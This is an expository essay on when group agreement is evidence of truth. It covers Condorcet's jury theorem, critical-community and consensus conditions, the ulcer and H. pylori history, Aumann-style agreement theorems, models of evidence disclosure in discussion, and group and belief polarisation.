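If both hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands the right way up 60 per cent of the time. A few tosses can easily go mostly wrong, but over many tosses the share of right ones settles near 60 per cent, well above half. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), a group of 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time has a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

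The same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2 per cent.

Now suppose 51 of the 101 voters take their answer from one newspaper and the other 50 from a second, and each paper is independently right 60 per cent of the time. The 51 always win, so the majority is right exactly when their newspaper is. The group therefore does no better than one person. When the two newspapers agree, the vote is 101 to 0. That looks overwhelming, but it is only as good as two witnesses agreeing on a yes-or-no question, and is right about 69 per cent of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on how many separate sources the voters relied on.

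Less copying than this can still make a large group unreliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by the statistician Philip Boland in which each voter ignores her own judgement with some probability and follows an opinion leader. If p is the probability that a voter's own judgement is correct, a very large group is still almost certain to reach the right answer when the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six for p = 0.6. Above that threshold, the group is wrong whenever the leader is.

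When there are more than two answers, a group can choose correctly even if each voter is usually wrong. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved that a very large group will almost certainly choose correctly if each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. With 11 answers, if voters are right 20 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly, the right answer gets about 20 per cent of the vote and each wrong answer gets about 8 per cent.

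The theorem assumes that one answer is correct, whatever the voters think, so it cannot show that a question has a correct answer. If 80 per cent of a large group think it wrong to eat fish, their agreement is evidence that it is wrong only if that question has a correct answer. The theorem also assumes that voters report what they believe, and people who upvote a comment may not be doing that.

### Why independence and competence pull apart

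Copying can undermine independence, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' judgements are usually not independent even if the voters never communicate. They imagine a government asking a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to one another. The economists all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and most rely on the same theoretical assumptions. Even the weather could affect all their judgements, by giving them headaches. Learning that one economist is wrong makes it more likely that the figures are misleading, and so that the others are wrong too.

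We can recover independence by holding fixed everything that affects the economists in common, including the figures, the theories and the weather. The remaining errors have private causes, such as an argument at home, so one economist's error doesn't make another's more likely. But their competence is then in doubt. An economist may be right about most questions in her field but unlikely to be right about one on which all the published figures mislead. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the similar example of a trial in which an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Nearly all the jurors will be wrong, even though jurors are right in most trials.

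Condorcet's jury theorem requires that people are competent and that their errors are independent, and both premises must hold in the same sense. This is hard to satisfy. People may well be competent on average over many questions, but their errors are then not independent. If we instead consider one particular question with its particular evidence, their errors may be independent, but we can't assume that they are competent.

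Large groups can do worse than individuals. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and each voter is right about them 99 per cent of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right about them 49 per cent of the time. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time overall. A huge group is almost certain to be right about the easy questions and wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only half the time.

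To rule out such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann replace competence with a weaker premise, a tendency to competence. Voters must be at least as likely to face a question on which their chance of being right exceeds one half by any given margin as one on which it falls short by the same margin. The premise fails in the example because voters face some questions on which their chance of being right is 49 per cent but none on which it is 51 per cent. If the premise holds and votes are independent on each particular question, Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups are more reliable still follows, but his conclusion that huge groups are practically infallible does not.

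For instance, suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, and 30 per cent of the time on the fifth. One voter is then right 62 per cent of the time overall, a majority vote among 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority vote in any larger group at most 80 per cent. The limit is the share of questions on which the evidence favours the right answer. Adding voters with the same evidence cannot raise it, although better evidence could. Discussion might therefore help if it makes the voters better informed, which is one reason Dietrich and Spiekermann do not regard it as a threat in itself.

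Their premise is much more plausible than Condorcet's, but whether it holds depends on which questions a group faces. People argue most about open questions, and the shared evidence may be misleading on an unusual number of these. The remaining conclusion also requires voters to be equally competent. If each newcomer is less competent than the last, adding people can make the majority less reliable.

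### Longino's critical community

If shared assumptions can mislead a whole profession, its members need some way to discover them. The American philosopher Helen Longino has proposed conditions for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) sets out. She begins from the observation that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. A rise in unemployment after an election, for example, supports the claim that the new government caused it only if one assumes that nothing else did, such as a recession abroad. People seldom notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, so Longino thinks that criticism from people with other assumptions is the only protection. She asks four things of a community:

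- It has places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members' beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- Its standards of argument are public, so that critics can appeal to them.
- It practises "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Anyone's perspective may initially contribute, but people can lose their standing if they fail to engage with criticism.

A consensus that has survived objections from people with the opportunity and standing to make them is better evidence of truth than one that nobody was free to challenge.

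Tempered equality is probably the most disputed of the four norms. A company that wants to delay regulation can keep raising objections and answering replies, and the community whose assumptions are in question then has to judge whether the company is engaging with criticism or only appearing to. Another difficulty is that all four norms concern how people treat criticism, so a community could satisfy them while every member relied on the same misleading data, if no critic had better data.

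Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, accepts that individual scientists are often biased. She judges communities by their theories' empirical successes, such as correct predictions and working technology. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success. This is rare, so she expects a healthy science to contain much lasting dissent.

Real scientific communities also fall short of Longino's norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites findings by John Ioannidis and colleagues that researchers seldom try to replicate one another's results and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Critics took 12 years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

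### Miller's three conditions

Miller considers how an outsider can decide whether to trust a consensus, and asks what would best explain it. The experts may know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, like a person who reads the right time from a broken watch. Misleading evidence or a shared prejudice may have led them all to the wrong answer. Or they may have agreed for reasons unconnected with evidence. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe levels. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

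According to Miller, knowledge best explains a community's agreement when three conditions hold together, each of which the community can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Social calibration:** the experts share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they are agreeing to the same thing. Miller's contrasting case is the document from a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, which reportedly secured agreement by leaving phrases such as "family planning" open to different interpretations.
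- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the experts differ in background, interests and funding.

Miller's second condition grew out of an exchange between Solomon and the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. Tucker held that if a large, varied and uncoerced group agrees, knowledge is the likely explanation, because its members share no bias that could explain the agreement. Solomon's historical studies suggested that different biases sometimes push people towards the same view. Tucker thought such a coincidence too improbable to take seriously, but Miller replies that Tucker had calculated the probability of complete agreement, which consensus does not require. If each of 100 people accepts a claim with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them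 do is about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Miller concludes that a varied group is not enough, and that one should check directly whether the evidence is varied.

Varied evidence is not enough either, he argues. In his imaginary case, population studies and chemical analyses all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but we then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the consensus better than knowledge does.

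One objection is that science produced good theories during the long period when it largely excluded women and many ethnic groups. Miller answers that diversity comes in degrees, and that some of the agreement from that period deserved less trust than it received. Biologists who pictured the egg as passive, for instance, overlooked its active role in fertilisation. A harder problem is that his conditions work against each other. Calibration requires shared standards and assumptions, which are the kind of common cause that makes experts err together. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the experts have ignored contrary evidence, especially if nobody has publicised it. If a consensus fails his conditions, Miller claims only that the agreement is no additional reason to believe it, not that the consensus is false.

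### How doctors changed their minds about ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Most result from infection with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, but for about thirty years from the mid-1950s the accepted view was that excess stomach acid caused them. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering the bacterium.

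Barry Marshall drank the bacteria in July 1984, stirred into beef broth, as the Lasker Foundation recounts. According to Good Morning America (2009), he developed the stomach pain, nausea and vomiting of gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which he had intended to induce. In the popular version, the profession instead laughed at Marshall and Robin Warren until Marshall drank the bacteria, developed ulcers and cured himself. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, describes the discovery as "widely ridiculed" and says Marshall documented the formation of his own ulcers. Marshall's experiment was evidence that the bacterium could make one healthy person ill, but it left open whether the bacterium caused ulcers.

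According to *Delayed Gratification*, many gastroenterologists scoffed when Marshall presented the work at a workshop in Brussels, but microbiologists began projects to look for the bacteria. Gastroenterologists had learned that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and microbiologists were less committed to that belief.

The sceptics also had reasons. Marshall found no consistent clinical pattern in the records of the first 25 patients he reviewed, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. A later study of 100 patients was much stronger, finding the bacteria in all the patients with duodenal ulcers and most of those with gastric ulcers, as The Irish Times' *Digesting the history of stomach ulcers and how science makes progress* (2022) reports. But the bacteria might have colonised ulcers that something else had caused. The existing treatment, neutralising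 or suppressing acid, also healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent with a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine. Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment, but the acid theory could explain that too, since the acid came back.

Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century. On the usual account, they took a bacterial cause seriously until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*, but his standing supposedly persuaded everyone to give up the search. Miller names Palmer's prestige as one of several separate causes of the mistaken consensus, along with the belief that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and drug companies' interest in selling antacids.

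Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Most researchers had apparently abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published, so his study can hardly have been the main reason they did. The search covered only one database, with mostly American papers, and could have missed others. But Radomski and colleagues also identify earlier reasons for the decline. Researchers had failed to reproduce experiments that linked particular bacteria to ulcers, surgeons had successfully treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress. Philosophers had often cited Palmer's study to show how quickly one misleading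 result can spread through a profession, and this evidence undermines the example.

The ulcer consensus resembles one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's difficult questions. Thousands of doctors saw patients recover on acid-reducing treatment, but each recovery supported the same conclusion, so the number of doctors who agreed added little. The evidence looked varied because it came from drugs, surgery and laboratory work on acid, but it showed only that acid contributes to ulcers, which is true, and not that acid starts them. The consensus was also weaker than it appeared by Miller's second condition, because researchers who reported bacteria in the stomach dismissed them as accidental or as a result of the ulcer. Only someone who knew those scattered reports could have noticed this weakness.

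Warren and Marshall supplied evidence that others could check. Flexible endoscopes, which became widely available in the late 1970s, let doctors take tissue samples safely from living patients. The bacteria were hard to grow. The laboratory had discarded 34 cultures after 48 hours without growth, and the thirty-fifth succeeded because it was left over a five-day Easter holiday. Once others could find and grow the organism, they could test whether eliminating it cured ulcers. Many ulcers stayed healed after it was eliminated. In 1994, ten years after Marshall's experiment, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

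John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, had reached a similar conclusion in 1958. Science-Based Medicine recounts that he treated ulcers with a pill containing antibiotics and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. Many patients testified that he had cured them, but satisfied patients also testify for treatments that do not work, and he had never seen or grown the bacteria. In 1967 he asked the Greek authorities to run a trial giving 50 patients his pill and 50 the conventional treatment. They refused, and the following year the Athens Medical Association's disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

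## Why honest reasoners should converge, and how they can converge on error

People in a discussion, unlike the voters in Condorcet's jury theorem, have to decide what to make of each other's opinions. If someone thinks a claim is probably true, and then learns that an equally honest and intelligent person thinks it is probably false, she has to ask what the other person knows. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, the two of them cannot continue to disagree.

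### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's result concerns two people who assign probabilities to the same claim and meet three conditions:

1. They have a common prior, meaning that they started with the same probabilities before either received any private information.
2. Each revises her probabilities by striking out the possibilities that her information excludes, and keeps the relative weights of the rest.
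3. Their present probabilities for the claim are common knowledge. Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

If all three hold, the two probabilities are equal, even if they rest on completely different evidence.

Common knowledge is much stronger than two people both knowing something. The philosopher John Collins illustrates this with a puzzle in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. Three children sit in a circle, all wearing red hats. Each can see the other two hats but not her own, which she knows is either red or white. When the teacher asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats, they all say no. The teacher then announces that at least one hat is red, which every child could already see, and asks again. The first child still says no, so the other two cannot both be wearing white. The second would then know that her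 own hat was red if the third child's were white, but she also says no, so the third child knows that hers is red. The announcement turned a fact that each child already knew into common knowledge, which let the third child learn from the others' answers.

The theorem has a short proof, which Collins illustrates by picturing every way the world might be as a point in a field. Red fences divide the field into plots, and Ruth cannot tell apart the points within any one of her plots. Blue fences do the same for Tom. To work out what Tom thinks, Ruth has to consider points beyond her own fence, and to work out what Tom thinks she thinks, she has to go further still. Their common knowledge is whatever holds everywhere inside the smallest area bounded on all sides by both red and blue fences.

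Suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's probability for some claim is 30 per cent. Then it must be 30 per cent in every red plot inside that area. It is therefore 30 per cent for the area as a whole, just as 30 per cent of all the marbles in several bags are green if 30 per cent of those in each bag are. If it is also common knowledge that Tom's probability is 40 per cent, the same reasoning gives 40 per cent for the whole area. But Ruth and Tom started with the same probabilities, so they must give the claim the same probability for the whole area, and their current probabilities cannot differ.

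### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

People seldom begin with common knowledge of each other's opinions, but they can reach it by talking. *Agreeing to disagree* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 1998) illustrates this with a playing card. Before anyone looks, the probability that it is the queen of hearts is 1/52. Suppose Ruth learns only that the card is red, Tom learns only that it is a heart, and each knows what sort of thing the other has learned. Ruth says 1/26 and Tom says 1/13. Tom would say 1/13 only if the card were a heart, so Ruth can infer what he learned and moves to 1/13 herself, rather than to a compromise between their two numbers.

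*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people who take turns stating their probabilities for an event, and revise them after each statement, will eventually agree if they share a prior and each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. There are only finitely many possibilities for the statements to rule out, so eventually they stop conveying anything new. Both probabilities are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

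This can take a long time. For any number of steps, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then suddenly agree. The opposite can happen too. In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), *Rational Dialogues*, two people agree on 1/4 four times over and then both jump to 3/4. A smaller version of their example needs a box of 80 cards. Each card carries a number, a letter and the word "yes" or "no", in these quantities:

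| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no |
| Number 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no |
| Number 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none |

Somebody draws a card marked 1A, tells Ruth only the number and tells Tom only the letter. Of the 36 cards with a 1, nine say "yes", so Ruth tells Tom that her probability for "yes" is 1/4. She would have said 1/4 for any number, so Tom learns nothing from it. He also says 1/4, since nine of the 36 A cards say "yes". Ruth can now tell that the letter is A, because every B card says "yes" and every C card says "no", and Tom would have been certain with either letter. Nine of the twelve 1A cards say "yes", so she moves to 3/4. Tom infers from this that the number is 1 and moves to 3/4 too. If they had stopped talking when they first agreed, they would have stayed at 1/4.

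In the same paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. The only exception is a series in which somebody claims complete certainty and the other person does not immediately agree. For example, a teacher's opinion could stay the same while her student's swings back and forth. So a reader who sees the opinions in an online quarrel, but not the information behind them, cannot conclude that the participants are irrational. The two economists find this comforting in a time of polarised debate. But they prove it by inventing, for each series, private information that would make it reasonable, and the people in an actual quarrel may have no such information.

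### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Two people can finish exchanging estimates and agree completely without having used everything they know. Suppose Ruth and Tom each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Ruth rolls a 6 and says the chance of a match is 1/6. Tom also says 1/6. Each would have said 1/6 whatever they had rolled, so neither learns anything, however often they repeat it. They agree, and their agreement is common knowledge. Yet if Ruth said "I rolled a 6", Tom would know whether their numbers matched.

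Pooled information, meaning everything the participants know between them, can thus support a different answer from the one they agree on. The 1982 paper calls such cases rare, because different pieces of information usually lead to different probabilities. Suppose both dice are slightly loaded, so that they show the faces from 1 to 6 with probabilities of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.0 per cent. If Ruth rolls a 6, she will say 17.0 per cent, so Tom will know what she rolled. However, this works only if people state their probabilities precisely and know which observation leads to each figure. Most people online just say "probably", and even rounding to the nearest whole number would make Ruth say 17 per cent after any roll except a 1.

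Two people who agree may also need to become more confident. Imagine a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and that lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. The coin is flipped twice. Ruth and Tom each see one flip, chosen separately at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90 per cent likely that the coin favours heads. Once they hear each other's figure, both should move to about 94 per cent, because they may have seen different flips. If they then say which flip they saw, they should move to about 99 per cent if the flips were different, and back to 90 per cent if they were the same. Likewise, two commenters who are both 90 per cent sure of something ought to ask each other whether they have read the same article.

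### Doubts about the conditions

In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible because another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They add that Aumann's theorem, from which this conclusion follows, required many strong assumptions.

Common knowledge is one of them. People who state their opinions face to face may come close to it, but someone who posts a reply on a forum cannot be sure that the other person has read it or thinks it sincere, let alone that the other person knows she knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, which theorists developed for situations where strict common knowledge seems impossible. The back-and-forth procedure also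 requires each person to work out what the other might have observed. Ruth can do this when the other person has seen a playing card, but not when a stranger has spent forty years reading about fish.

The common prior is harder to defend. Suppose one person thinks it 10 per cent likely that fish feel pain and another thinks it 60 per cent likely. They see the same experiment, whose result is three times as likely if fish feel pain as if they do not. By the ordinary rules of probability, the first should move to 25 per cent and the second to about 82 per cent. They have shared all their evidence and made no mistake, and they still disagree. Defenders of a common prior, which economists associate with John Harsanyi, reply that rational people should differ only because they have different information. But the rules of probability cover how people should revise their starting points, not what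 those should be.

Collins challenges the condition for a different reason. Nobody can know something false, but rational people sometimes believe false things because the evidence misleads them. He therefore asks what happens to the theorem if people are certain of things instead of knowing them. A person may then be certain of something false, and Collins calls the situations in which this happens her blindspots. She cannot coherently think that she is in one now, just as she cannot coherently think "it is raining, but I falsely believe that it is", although other people can think it of her.

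Collins proves that the theorem still holds after this change if the two people have the same prior and each gave zero probability in advance to their own blindspots. But if Ruth gave zero probability to hers, and Tom has the same prior, then Tom also gave zero probability to Ruth's blindspots. This means he was sure beforehand that she would never be certain of anything false, and he had no reason to be. Collins concludes that people with beliefs about each other's beliefs cannot coherently have equal priors, and that the theorem is correct but "vacuous".

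His closing example is structured like a game with three doors and a prize behind one. Tom has heard a rumour that the prize is never behind the third door, and he is certain it is true. Ruth thinks the rumour is worthless. So Tom gives the first door a probability of 1/2, while Ruth gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's figure and the reason for it, and neither has reasoned badly.

The argument depends on Tom's complete certainty. If he were only 95 per cent sure, he would have no blindspot in Collins's sense, and he and Ruth could discuss how reliable the rumour is. They might still disagree, but it would be because they started from different assumptions or because one of them had not yet told the other something. Collins considers a similar way to avoid the problem, which is to count as evidence only what people cannot be wrong about, such as that an object looks yellow to them. He replies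 that it is notoriously difficult to infer how things are from how they look.

A disagreement that outlasts a long and honest exchange does not prove that anybody is irrational, but it suggests that the two sides should look for an assumption they do not share, a source that only one of them trusts, or evidence that nobody has mentioned yet.

### How a correct majority can lose the argument

People who exchange evidence directly, as Ruth and Tom should have done with their dice, can go wrong if only some of the evidence comes out. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group choosing between two options, a and b. Each option has a fixed number of pieces of evidence supporting it, and the better option is defined as the one with more. Each person finds some of the pieces at random and favours the option that more of them support. The group votes, and anyone who disagrees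 with the majority tries to correct it by disclosing all the evidence she has for her own option. Everyone adds this evidence to their own and votes again. The discussion ends when nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

In a three-person example, five pieces of evidence favour a and four favour b, so a is better. Each person has found three pieces. The first two each have two for a and one for b, and the third has one for a and two for b. The group votes for a by two to one, which is correct. The third person, who thinks the others are making a mistake, then discloses her two pieces for b. The first two now each count two pieces for a against three for b, and change their minds. All three favour b, so no one dissents and the discussion ends.

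The group went wrong even though nobody lied or ignored an argument. This happened because the majority had no reason to speak while its view was winning, and had changed its mind by the time that view was losing. If no two people held the same piece of evidence for a, the group together held all five pieces for a and at most four for b.

In a large group, the outcome depends on how much evidence each person found beforehand. Bauer and Haret assume that everyone finds the same odd number of pieces, so nobody starts out undecided. By Condorcet's reasoning, a correct majority is then almost certain at the start. Unless everyone already agrees, the minority is also large enough that its members together hold all the evidence for b, and they disclose it. After that, a person still favours a only if she herself found more pieces of evidence for a than there are for b in total.

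With five pieces for a and four for b, the shares of a very large group that favour each option develop like this:

| | Each person finds three pieces | Each person finds five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60% for a, 40% for b | 64% for a, 36% for b |
| After b's supporters disclose | 100% for b | 1% for a, 83% for b, 16% undecided |
| After a's remaining supporters disclose | nobody left to disclose | 100% for a |

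People who have found three pieces have at most three for a, so they all accept b because of its four, and the error is permanent. Among people who have found five pieces, about one in 126 has all five for a. These few now dissent, so they disclose their pieces, and everyone else can see that a is better. A group of 1,000 will almost certainly include such a person. A group of 100 will include none about 45 per cent of the time, and will then stay with b.

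In general, Bauer and Haret prove that a very large group almost certainly ends up with the worse option if each person finds no more pieces than there are in favour of that option. If people find more, the group almost certainly ends up with the better option within two rounds, except in an intermediate range where ties are common and the theorem gives no answer. They concede that the discouraging case is probably more realistic. With 60 pieces for a and 40 for b, for example, everyone would have to find at least 41 of the 100 pieces before forming an opinion to avoid that case.

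Stopping the discussion early can also do harm. On Google Maps, a business owner can reply to a review, but users cannot reply to the owner, so the exchange ends when, in the model, the original majority may need to answer. Bauer and Haret prefer the practice of most computer science conferences, where reviewers can reply to each other as often as they need.

In their simulations, groups whose members had found little evidence did better when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find than evidence for the other. Supporters of the better option then began as a minority, so they were the ones who spoke up.

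The model leaves out much of what happens in a polarised thread. Its members cannot reject evidence or hold it back for tactical reasons, and they weigh every piece equally. They also ignore what they could learn from other people's votes. The first person in the small example could have inferred from the second person's vote that there was evidence for a that she had not heard. If she had reasoned as Ruth did about the playing card, she might not have given way.

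### Should people aim to agree?

If honest reasoners tend to converge, perhaps people should try to converge. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum whose members want to improve their reasoning, have disagreed about this. The fifth guideline in Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* begins "Aim for convergence on truth" and asks people to behave as if the others in the discussion have the same aim. He means that people who disagree should each try to see more of what is true, rather than try to move towards each other. He thinks that anyone who seeks the truth in this way will inevitably come closer to everyone else who is seeking it. He also recommends giving people an extra chance or two before deciding that they are arguing in bad faith, because misunderstandings are much more common.

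"Inevitably" is too strong. The two people with different starting assumptions about fish both revised their beliefs correctly but remained far apart. Bauer and Haret's three people sought the truth but converged on the wrong option.

Zack M. Davis, another contributor, argued that telling people to aim for convergence is like discouraging them from betting. In his example, the price in a betting market implies an 85 per cent probability of rain on Saturday. A trader who thinks the probability is 80 per cent can pay 15 cents for a bet against rain that she values at 20, and her purchases push the price towards 80. If the price ends up accurate, it is because traders look for errors in it, not because they try to agree. Davis thinks that discussion works in the same way, and that people should speak up when they notice something the discussion has got wrong or left out. Ideal reasoners would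 never disagree, and so would never bet against each other, but he thinks that people do not become more like ideal reasoners by copying their agreement. In his view, it is better to state real disagreements openly than to put on a show of consensus.

One commenter replied that a bettor gains by hiding information, whereas the point of a discussion is to share it. Someone with a weather model ten times as accurate as everyone else's has every reason to keep it secret, and even to praise the worse models. Davis accepted that this difference was important and that his original argument had not dealt with it adequately. Another critic thought that he had misread the guideline, which asks people to aim at the truth and expect agreement to follow. The trader in the rain market also expects agreement, since the price should move towards her estimate, and if it does not, she has a reason to reconsider.

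The two sides remained further apart on whether the other person's aims matter. Davis held that he could judge an argument on its merits whoever made it. He thought learning from what someone writes was much like learning from a photograph, so he saw no need to give the writer extra chances to show good faith. He was more worried about groups that congratulate themselves on being collaborative while dismissing awkward arguments as uncharitable.

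His critics answered that people often cannot judge the merits. If two people argue about theoretical physics in front of an audience that knows less than they do, a smooth but sloppy argument may win more support than a calculation few readers can follow, so both are tempted to be smooth. Another commenter said he found it harder to weigh a counterargument honestly when the person making it was hostile. Davis's position is therefore strongest where readers can check the arguments for themselves.

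The three people in Bauer and Haret's model followed something close to Davis's advice, since they spoke only when they thought the group was wrong. As a result, the two who held most of the evidence for a never mentioned it. Sabien recommends that people in a conversation that is going badly say both what they believe and why. If the three had done this from the start, and no two of them had held the same piece of evidence for a, they would have kept their correct answer. In a thread with thousands of participants, this habit would produce many repeated reasons, and the model does not include the time and effort of reading them.

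## How discussion divides people who want the truth

The people in Bauer and Haret's model ended up agreeing on the wrong option. Other discussions leave people further apart. This happens when members of a camp talk each other into a more extreme view, or when opposing camps each grow surer after hearing the other. Some of these people may be dishonest or stubborn, but discussion can also divide people who are trying to get the answer right.

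### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups, so participants talked with people who largely shared their outlook. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives were more conservative. In their 2006 working paper, they also reported that opinions became more uniform within the groups, while the division between the two cities grew significantly.

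The experiment was small, and all its groups were like-minded, so it could not separate the effect of talking to allies from the effect of talking at all. *Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, a later British experiment, made that comparison by randomly assigning Labour and Conservative supporters to online groups to discuss a new government policy on immigration and asylum. According to Political Science Now's *Echo Chambers Polarize*, people who talked only with their own side became more polarised than people who also heard the other side.

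*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) reviews two classic psychological explanations for group polarisation. The first is that people base their position on the arguments they can recall, and members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side. Suppose five opponents of a higher minimum wage each know two arguments against it and one in favour. If their arguments against are all different, but they all know the same argument in favour, each will know ten against and one in favour after the discussion, and will have good reason to be surer than before. If instead they all know the same two arguments against, and each knows a different one in favour, they will end with two against and five in favour, and should moderate or abandon their view. This explanation therefore predicts when a group will move to an extreme and when it will not.

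The other explanation is social comparison. People want to hold views that their group approves of, so they watch what others say and adjust. Some begin by underestimating how strongly the group feels, and reveal their own strong opinion only after others have revealed theirs. Others adopt whatever view seems popular. Polarisation is stronger when something reminds people that they belong to the group, which fits this explanation better than the one about arguments. Both processes can occur in the same conversation.

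Exchanging new arguments teaches a group's members something about the minimum wage, even if the arguments all come from one side, whereas learning only what their friends approve of does not. This difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the group's conclusion.

### How the same evidence can move people apart

Members of a like-minded group at least end up close together. Belief polarisation between people who hear the same evidence is more puzzling. One cause is that they often have to judge a source's reliability and its claims at the same time.

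Suppose A thinks a claim 80 per cent likely and B thinks it 20 per cent likely. A source that neither knows asserts the claim. Both think the source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or bad, meaning wrong 90 per cent of the time. They expect it to be right half the time, so its assertion gives neither a reason to change their mind about the claim.

The assertion does give A and B evidence about the source. By A's estimate, a good source would have asserted this claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a bad one with probability 0.26. Since the two were equally likely beforehand, A now thinks the source is good with probability 0.74. The same calculation from B's starting point gives 0.26.

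The source then asserts a new claim, on another subject, which A and B both thought 50 per cent likely. A expects the source to be right with probability 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69, and so moves to 69 per cent. B treats the assertion as evidence against the claim and moves to 31 per cent. They agreed about the new claim, heard the same assertion and calculated correctly, but now they disagree.

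The split lasts only until the first claim is settled to the satisfaction of both. If A and B learn that it was true, each will think it 90 per cent likely that the source is good and 82 per cent likely that the new claim is true. If they learn that it was false, both will put the new claim at 18 per cent.

Hahn and colleagues call this way of judging sources "expectation-based" updating, because people compare what a source says with what they already believe. They contrast it with recording how often a source turns out to be right, as a manufacturer does when assessing a new pregnancy test. Most people have no such record for a witness in a trial, or for climate scientists they have never met. They also usually assume that a stranger is right somewhat more often than not. If a stranger tells them that the Earth is flat, they should then consider a flat Earth very slightly more likely and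 trust the stranger less. Some philosophers consider this strategy rational, and experiments suggest that people use it.

To test the strategy in a whole community, Hahn and colleagues simulated networks of 30, 60 or 90 people who all started out 50 per cent sure of one claim. At each of 50 steps, a person had a 10 per cent chance of receiving evidence from the world, which was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Anyone more than 80 per cent sure might also tell her neighbours. In some runs people adjusted their trust by expectation, and in others they always assumed that a source was right 66 per cent of the time. Every person had a twin who received the same evidence from the world but never talked to anyone. Hahn and colleagues counted a population as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was equally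 sure that it was false.

The simulated people polarised more when they adjusted their trust in others and when they talked, and the two together could have more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks also increased polarisation, while better evidence from the world reduced it. People with fixed trust, who could not come to distrust anybody, still polarised if they talked. A cluster of neighbours who had started with misleading evidence could keep supporting one another's beliefs. The simulated people also made the honest mistake of assuming that all their sources were independent, so they counted a neighbour who was repeating another neighbour as a new source.

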